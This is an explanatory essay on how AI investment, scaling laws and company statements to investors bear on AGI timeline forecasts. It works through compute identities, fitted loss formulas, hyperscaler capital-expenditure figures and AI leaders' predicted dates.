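# Scaling laws, AGI timelines and what investors expect from AI

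## Why do investors' reasons matter to AGI forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, arrives. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. Many such forecasts start from compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Since 2022, the companies that buy most of it have raised their yearly spending about fivefold. Whether that is a reason to expect AGI sooner depends partly on why they are spending.

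These dates depend heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, defines AGI slightly more loosely, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

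### How money enters a forecast

A compute-based forecast needs an estimate of how much compute it would take to train AGI, and a projection of when some developer will have that much. The projection rests on an identity:

effective training compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending here means the budget for a training run. Computation per dollar rises as chips get better and cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a newer training method needs to match an older one, so a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of the budget. (How far extra compute lowers a model's error is a separate matter, which scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, try to capture.)

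In a hypothetical example, spending on the largest run doubles every year, computation per dollar grows by a quarter and algorithmic efficiency doubles, so effective compute grows fivefold a year. If AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run, as one forecaster in this example believes, developers get there in 5.7 years. If spending stops growing after year 3 but the other two trends continue, effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year from then on, and developers need about 7.8 years in total.

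| Year | Spending | Computation per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.56 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.95 | 8 | 125 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.44 | 16 | 313 |
| 6 | 8 | 3.81 | 64 | 1,953 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.96 | 256 | 12,207 |

Effective compute now passes 10,000 after 7.8 years, about two years late. It keeps growing because a flat budget still pays for a training run every year, and better chips and methods multiply what the budget buys. The delay is longer if the threshold is higher. If AGI needs a millionfold increase, the same halt in spending growth delays it by a little over four years, so a forecaster who expects AGI to be hard has more reason to care whether investors keep raising the budget.

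The identity holds by definition, but its three factors affect one another. A richer lab can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. A rush of orders can also raise chip prices, so that some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips.

The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, rather than AGI. Cotra based her estimates of the compute requirement on biology. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, on the order of 10^24 operations. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, around 10^41 operations. She also projected that a developer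 would be willing to spend about $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and that this amount would then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Together with her projections for hardware and algorithms, these estimates gave a median date of around 2050.

Cotra chose that spending path in advance, so AI progress within the model could not change it. Economists call such an input exogenous. Spending is endogenous when the model calculates it from AI progress and investors' beliefs. For example, AI that automates some office work could earn revenue, which would attract more capital.

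The choice between treating spending as exogenous or endogenous matters when actual spending exceeds the projection. With exogenous spending, the forecaster enters the higher figure and gets an earlier date. In an endogenous model, the forecaster has to explain why spending was higher. AI may have progressed faster than expected, and the forecaster has already entered that progress elsewhere in the model. Investors may instead have become more hopeful, or borrowing may have become cheaper. These explanations imply different paths for future spending, and so different dates.

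### The scale of the money

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centers and power. Most of it comes from five hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five firms' total at $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecast for 2026, published in June, was $755 billion, or about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

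The companies' third-quarter results have since overtaken the June forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of these disclosures, gives the latest guidance for the four largest spenders. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reported guidance of $90–95 billion.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
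| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | about 775–835 |

The range in the last cell is wide mainly because Oracle's financial year ends in May. The low end uses the $55.7 billion Oracle spent in the year to May 2026, as reported in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026), and the high end uses its guidance for the following year. Microsoft's finance chief blamed the company's small cut on late deliveries of capacity from other firms and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

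Headline spending totals differ because reporters count different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports $828 billion for five firms, leaving out Oracle but including SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) counts only the four largest spenders and reports more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

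Wachter and Wachter estimate spending of $1,090 billion for 2027. They built this estimate firm by firm from disclosed contracts, leases and capacity targets, because no company had issued formal guidance for the year. In their autumn results, Amazon also said it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said it expects a significant increase.

These totals can't be used directly in the compute identity. They include Amazon's warehouses and other assets unrelated to AI, which made up part of the roughly $150 billion a year that the five firms were spending before the boom. They also leave out smaller data-center owners, which added about $38 billion in 2025. The largest problem is that hyperscalers use many of their chips to run finished models for customers, or rent them out for ordinary computing, while Cotra's $1 billion was the price of one training run. So when capital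 expenditure doubles, training budgets can rise by more or less than that, depending on how many of the chips the firms and their tenants use for training.

### What an investor has to believe

Wachter and Wachter write that the five firms "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately." They then work backward from the spending to the growth that would justify it. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they choose. The inference is difficult because quite different beliefs can justify the same purchase.

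An expected return is the probability-weighted gain on an investment, after discounting later income because a dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar now. Suppose two investors are each considering a data center that costs $10 billion. The first sees an 80% chance that it earns $8 billion in discounted income and a 20% chance that AI takes over much of office work and it earns $30 billion. The expected income is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = $12.4 billion, a gain of $2.4 billion, even though this investor thinks a loss is much more likely than a profit. The second has no opinion about AGI but holds a contract from a reliable customer worth $12.4 billion in discounted income. Both investors build, so an outsider who sees only the construction can't tell whether the investor is betting on a 20% chance of automation or relying on an ordinary contract.

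The lifespan of the assets somewhat narrows the possible reasons for investing. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment. Fitzgerald reports that such equipment generally has a useful life of six years, so servers bought in 2026 will be near the end of theirs in 2032. An investor who expects AGI in 2045 cannot count on it to recover the cost of those servers, and must either expect earlier income or believe that building now secures a place in the later market. Buildings have useful lives of seven to 40 years, which gives investors longer to recover their cost.

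### Spending as cause and as evidence

Spending on AI can speed up progress toward AGI, reflect evidence a forecaster already has, or reveal information the forecaster lacks. A single purchase can do all three, and each calls for a different adjustment to the forecast.

Spending contributes to AI progress by buying computing power, regardless of the buyer's motive. A chip performs the same number of operations whether a company buys it because it fears its rivals or because it believes in AGI. How much progress the chip brings is less certain. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe developers' data-center plans as a bet that computing power will remain important. They think shortages of data or energy could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

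Investors' motives matter for future spending because they determine what would stop it. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Companies with negative free cash flow have to draw on their savings or raise money from outside, which gives lenders and shareholders more say over the next budget. If those backers are counting on signed orders, a run of cancellations could end the growth in spending even while AI keeps improving. A disappointing generation of models could also end it, despite full order books, if they are counting on AGI.

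Spending can also repeat what the forecaster already knows. Suppose a new model does far better than expected on a public test. The forecaster moves the AGI date forward, and investors who read the same result put up more money. If the forecaster then treats the investment as a further sign that AGI is near, the test result has counted twice. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas after hearing the weather forecast gives a neighbor who heard the same broadcast no extra reason to expect rain. In the language of probability, the broadcast screens off the order: once the neighbor knows the first, the second adds nothing. (The comparison breaks down in one respect, since umbrellas do not cause rain and chips do contribute to AI progress.)

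Sarma and colleagues may not worry enough that investment and AGI forecasts can influence each other. They list investment among the inputs with real predictive value because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game." They also argue that the shift toward earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods: expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. But compute-based models take investment trends as an input, and they say these models increasingly shape investment in AI. An investor who reads a forecast that AGI will arrive soon may spend more, and that spending then moves the next forecast's date closer, even though no one has learned anything new about AI.

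Spending is better evidence about AGI when the spenders know something that outsiders do not. A company that trains its own models sees results months before release, and it may know how much its systems speed up its own research. A large order for chips could be the first public sign of that knowledge. Companies also have private information that has little bearing on AGI, such as how many customers want to rent ordinary computing. A forecaster who sees only total spending cannot tell which kind of information led to it.

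Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion in January to $220 billion by July. A forecaster who had assumed $200 billion should add whatever part of the extra $20 billion will go into training, whatever Amazon's reasons. Any further change to the forecast date for AGI depends on those reasons. If Amazon was responding to published results that the forecaster had already taken into account, the date should not change further. If it was responding to new contracts for cloud services, the date should move closer only to the extent that demand for today's AI helps predict when AGI will arrive. If Amazon had unpublished evidence that the next models are much more capable, a larger change would be justified.

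Whether AI spending supports forecasts of early AGI depends first on why investors expect returns. Their expectations may rest, to varying degrees, on scaling laws, AI leaders' own timelines and the value of automating labor, or on other things, such as existing orders or fear of losing to rivals. The evidence that persuades investors may also influence AGI forecasts. If it does, high spending and forecasts of early AGI have a common cause, and neither is independent support for the other.

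## Can a scaling law predict revenue?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from the compute, parameters and data used to train it. A lower loss leads to revenue only if it brings higher scores on benchmarks (standard tests), those scores mean that the model can do useful tasks, and customers pay for those tasks. The developer makes a profit only if customers pay more than it spends. Researchers predict loss well, at least while they keep the training method fixed. Their predictions get worse for the later steps, and nobody has a comparable law for what customers will pay or what developers will earn.

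### The formulas

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted three power laws:

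L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is compute, assuming that the developer divides it optimally between model size and training. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ come from the fit and are about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters, 5.4 × 10^13 tokens and 2.7 × 10^28 operations. They depend on how the researchers cut text into tokens, so only the exponents mean much outside this experiment. Each formula holds when the quantity in it is the only bottleneck.

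With a compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 = 0.891. A model with a loss of 3.00 would get to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would take it to 2.38. The typical probability it gives to the right token would rise from 5.0% to 6.9% and then 9.2%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Each doubling of the model or the dataset alone also lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

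These formulas let the loss fall to zero, which can't happen, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. They expected the trend to break there or earlier. Within two years, DeepMind's Gopher model came close, using 5.76 × 10^23 operations.

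At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. The next term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with fixed compute has to trade model size against data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher,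 which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks and, being smaller, cost less to run.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, these give a loss of 1.97. Ten times the compute, split equally between model size and data, lowers the loss to 1.92.

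That is a cut of under 3%, compared with 11% from the older formula. But the part of the loss above the floor falls by 34%, from 0.157 to 0.104. The extra money bought either a 3% improvement or a 34% one, depending on which of these measures matters to users, and the formula doesn't show which one does. The formula's errors also grow as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the run it predicts, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

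### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of a scaling law on a commercial model. The company fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is again a floor, to models that each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any of that run's results, and the actual loss matched closely. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

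OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from small models that used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The company excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

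The method only works on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore can't predict when a larger model will start to solve problems that no smaller model can, and a new product may well depend on that. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict." On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

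The forecast reduced the risk to funders that an expensive training run would go wrong for technical reasons. It did not estimate how many people would pay for GPT-4.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A small change in loss can make a large difference to a test score. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain this with an idealized formula. If a correct answer takes T tokens in a row, and errors on them are independent, then

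accuracy = e^(−L × T)

where L is now the loss above the floor. Suppose L falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and then to 0.0025. On answers of 100 tokens, accuracy rises from 37% to 61% to 78%. On answers of 1,000 tokens it goes from almost zero to 0.7% to 8%. The same steady progress in loss looks rapid on one test and barely visible on the other.

Halving the error rate requires halving L once accuracy is high. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 90 times the compute, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents. The corrected exponents give about 50 times the compute.

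Scores on actual benchmarks are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved. Results also depended on details of the setup. On one set of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but went up and down in another's.

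Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results by predicting scores directly from compute, without using the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted −ln Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is compute, and A and α differ between benchmarks. They used the fit to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any included in it. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on grade-school math problems.

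I think these findings are less opposed than their titles suggest.

Apple's researchers kept their architecture and data mixture fixed and used a formula that allows an S-shaped curve, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted only close fits to a simpler trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same. The correspondence is weaker when the data changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss that differ substantially in task performance. A developer can keep its methods fixed for one planned run, but an investor looking five years ahead has to expect them to change. A 6.7-fold increase in compute would take little more than a year at the fivefold annual growth rate in the earlier hypothetical example.

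In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores changes as methods change. Using thousands of models released since 2022, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. On all six benchmarks, an S-curve in the logarithm of compute fit these scores well. On four of them, a curve fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's. On hard math problems, the curve kept rising over time, so later models scored higher with the same compute. That helps AI progress but can hurt whoever paid for the earlier compute, because a rival can later match the score with less compute.

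### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now follow this initial training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted its results with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting share and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. For example, suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61%, B = 1 and M = 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). It solves 45.5% of problems after 10,000 GPU-hours, 58.2% after 100,000 and 60.7% after a million, so the last 900,000 GPU-hours add 2.5 percentage points.

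Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52% to 61%, so one method's ceiling doesn't necessarily limit the next method.

Doubling the compute is a much shorter extrapolation than the 10,000-fold one OpenAI made for loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds predictions reliable up to twice the compute in math, with more variation in coding and planning. It compares the S-curve with a formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, and both fit the data almost perfectly. Most training runs stop long before any plateau would show, so the results so far don't establish which formula is right. The difference matters to investors because gains run out under the S-curve but continue under the logarithmic formula.

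Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which Bengio and colleagues credit with particularly large gains on complex problems in math, software engineering and science. This affects profit differently from training, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every query. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that computation at the time of use adds a cost to each query. The paper also finds that, among correctly solved problems, the length of the model's output grows as a power law with the size of the problem.

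Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), an answer of 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as one of 500, and models that reason for longer sometimes abandon a correct answer. Suppose a short answer costs 1 cent and is right 70% of the time, while a long one costs 16 cents and is right 80% of the time. Over 100 questions, the long answers would cost $15 more and ten more of them would be right, which is $1.50 per extra correct answer. A law firm might be willing to pay that, but someone looking for a recipe probably wouldn't.

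### From scores to useful work

Little data connects training compute to the work a model can do. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found only seven systems with both a training compute estimate and a time horizon from the evaluator METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of 27 closed systems, including all the closed systems in the sample from 2026. *BRIDGE* (2026) converts benchmark results into human task times and finds that the length of task models can complete doubles about every six months. This trend over time combines the effects of compute and better methods, so it doesn't show what another billion dollars of compute would buy.

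People also have to use the model well. In Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*,

 's model, a worker has limited time and decides how much of it to spend on each AI-assisted project.

A better AI raises total output if the worker rates it accurately, but output can fall if the worker overrates it. For example, someone with 40 hours a week spends an hour checking each AI draft and gets 95% of them right, for 38 good reports. When a better AI arrives, this person decides that 40 minutes is enough. The week now yields 60 reports, but the shorter checks miss more errors and only 60% are right, leaving 36 good reports. In the model, underrating the AI only slows the rise in output.

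Qi and Wang also collect evidence that models' gains on tests don't always carry over to the workplace. In a trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers expected AI to make them over 20% faster but took 19% longer. Merali found that the productivity gains from larger models shrink when the work involves many steps with tools. Both results are poor evidence about what current models can do, because they date from 2025 and coding agents have improved a great deal since. But the results still show that users can misjudge how much a model helps them, so early sales are an unreliable guide to lasting demand.

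### From useful work to payment and profit

The price a customer will pay for the best model depends on how much better it is than a cheaper one. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched the leaders' capabilities in less than a year. They also compare a developer that keeps raising its budget with one whose budget is fixed, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the performance gap between the two closes in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On measures without a limit, the gap generally persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute.

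Suppose the leading model succeeds on 99% of tasks and a cheap one on 96%, and that a few years later the figures are 99.9% and 99.2%. A customer who cares about the success rate sees the gap shrink from 3 points to 0.7, and will pay less and less for the leader. Another customer cares about the average number of attempts per failure, and sees the leader's advantage grow from 100 against 25 to 1,000 against 125. The scores alone therefore aren't enough to predict which developer will earn more.

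Even a very valuable model can lose money. Imagine that a developer spends $10 billion on a model that 10 million customers each value at $3,000 a year, or $30 billion in total. If a free model gives them $2,600 of that value, the developer can charge at most $400. After $100 per customer in running costs, it keeps at most $3 billion a year. If the free model matches the paid one after a year, the developer will have recovered less than a third of its investment.

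### Altman's argument for spending more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for continued investment in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025. He claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it," that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He concluded that OpenAI saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future."

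If intelligence is the logarithm of spending, each tenfold increase in spending adds one level of intelligence. The argument then depends on how much more valuable each level is than the last. The table compares five hypothetical value curves, all starting with $2 billion of value from $1 billion of spending.

| Spending, $ billions | Value adds $2 billion per level | Value triples | Value grows tenfold | Value grows 4-fold, then 16-fold, then 64-fold | Value jumps at a threshold |
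|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 18 | 200 | 128 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 54 | 2,000 | 8,192 | 3,000 |

Value that triples with each level grows exponentially, but the investor still loses $4 billion at the second level and $946 billion at the fourth. Exponential growth is enough only if value rises at least as fast as spending, which here grows tenfold per level. The column with the increasing growth rate is super-exponential, as Altman describes. It shows a loss at $10 billion of spending and an enormous gain at $1 trillion. This growth can't continue for long, because one more level, at 256-fold, would bring the value to about $2,100 trillion, many times the world's annual output. Altman's conclusion requires the curve to hold only for the "near future," but the post gives no estimate of its shape or of where it flattens.

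Intelligence has no natural unit, so the logarithm matters less to this argument than it seems to. Combined, the claims about intelligence and value imply that value will keep rising at least in proportion to spending. Scaling laws support the claim that technical gains are predictable, but they provide no evidence about value.

Altman also writes of "socioeconomic" value, much of which goes to users. In the tenfold column, value is always twice the spending, so a developer that earns less than half of that value as revenue loses money at every level of spending. Falling AI prices make it harder to earn that share. If the price drops tenfold in a year, customers have to use ten times as much to keep revenue the same. Altman expects lower prices to bring "much more use," but doesn't say whether that means more than ten times as much.

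### Do returns diminish?

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws bring diminishing returns, and that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss improves performance on relevant tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors put about half a trillion dollars into the mistaken idea that more data and chips would produce AGI. He quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said of scaling laws in late 2024 that "these are not physical laws." Nadella described them as observations that may stop holding, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production.

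Nadella's point is sound, since no established theory guarantees that the fitted curves will continue. Microsoft still planned to more than double its capital expenditure in 2026. Either Nadella thought the trend was likely enough to continue, or Microsoft had reasons to build that didn't depend on it.

Marcus's evidence that scaling had failed was weaker. One example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that still made elementary mistakes despite using 15 times its predecessor's compute. With an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the compute cuts loss by only 13%, so the mistakes are compatible with the scaling law. Marcus also doubted that longer reasoning would rescue the industry, and a year later Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. His warning about profit is more convincing. He argues that companies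 with much the same methods end up in a price war, which can happen however capable their models become.

The main reply to diminishing returns is that value may rise steeply once a model passes some threshold. Suppose a customer will hand over a 20-step job only if the AI completes it at least 80% of the time. An AI that is 90% reliable at each step completes 12% of jobs and earns nothing. At 99% per step, it completes 82%, and the customer starts paying for whole jobs.

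Reaching that threshold through larger pretraining runs alone would be prohibitively expensive. The error per step has to fall tenfold, which takes about 400,000 times the compute under the corrected Hoffmann exponents and Fogelson and colleagues' idealized formula. But Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, so the threshold may be much closer than the formula for loss implies.

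Investors still have to guess where the threshold is. In the last column of the table, the first three levels cost $111 billion and return $6 billion, and investors can't tell from those returns that the next level will be different. Spending the next $1 trillion makes sense only if an investor sees at least a one-in-three chance that the threshold is at that level.

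## What have AI companies told investors about AGI?

AI companies have given investors their own guesses about the AGI threshold since 2019. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell at first, so its first backers were betting mostly on AGI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had quarterly revenue of about $17 billion by the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It told investors a good deal about its need for compute and about AI that speeds up AI research.

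### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise more money than donors would give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. OpenAI warned these private investors that they might lose their whole investment and, without saying when AGI might arrive, advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation," since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world."

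An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If every other outcome paid nothing, the investor needed at least a 1% chance of reaching that cap to break even on average. The required chance would be higher after discounting for the wait and for OpenAI's own doubt about what a billion dollars would be worth by then. Altman told an audience in May 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to repay investors.

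Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. The companies announced that the money would support work toward AGI. They also agreed that OpenAI would run on Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling technology developed along the way, so Microsoft could gain from the deal even if OpenAI never built AGI.

An internal email suggests that Microsoft was more concerned about catching up with Google than about AGI. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and the company's co-founder Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in machine learning. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of a Google language model because its infrastructure was not good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. The email became public in 2024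 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The legible part is about catching up with Google, but long passages are blacked out, so Scott may have had other reasons too.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny that it had been reached.

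### Anthropic's 2023 deck

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, where he is now chief executive. In an interview that Contrary Research quotes, Amodei recalled that the group believed models would keep improving as developers added compute, and that "there's almost no end to this." They also believed that scaling alone would not make models safe.

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch published details of a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing private investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months and use about 10^25 operations, roughly 17 times the compute of DeepMind's Gopher. Anthropic wrote that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy." It added that the companies with the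 best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

Investors needed both claims to be true, because close rivals would push down the price of even very valuable automation. The claim about automation has held up fairly well, at least in software. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The claim about rivals looks wrong so far, since OpenAI and Google still compete closely with Anthropic and cheaper open models are not far behind.

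### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote it for the general public and US officials rather than for investors, but later started an investment fund based on its ideas. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." His reasoning resembles the compute identity. Physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. He argued that a few more years of this growth, plus the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent, would produce another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the gap between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. After that, AI systems doing AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

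Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He may well be right, since Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for that year from five firms alone, with about $940 billion of it due to the boom if those firms would otherwise have kept spending $150 billion a year. But a correct spending forecast would add little support to his date for AGI, because readers persuaded by his essay had a reason to invest, and their money helped make the forecast come true.

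### The leaders' dates

Company leaders have also given dates in interviews and essays. The table converts phrases such as "two to three years" into calendar years.

| Leader | Target | Earlier date | Date given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Superintelligence | 2030s (said in 2024) | Early versions around 2028 |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 (said in 2024) | As early as 2027 |
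| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | All human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 (said in 2025) | 2028–2029 |
| Legg (Google DeepMind) | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Around 2028 (said in 2011) | More likely than not before 2028 |
| Musk (xAI) | Smarter than any one person | By 2025 (said in 2020) | 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

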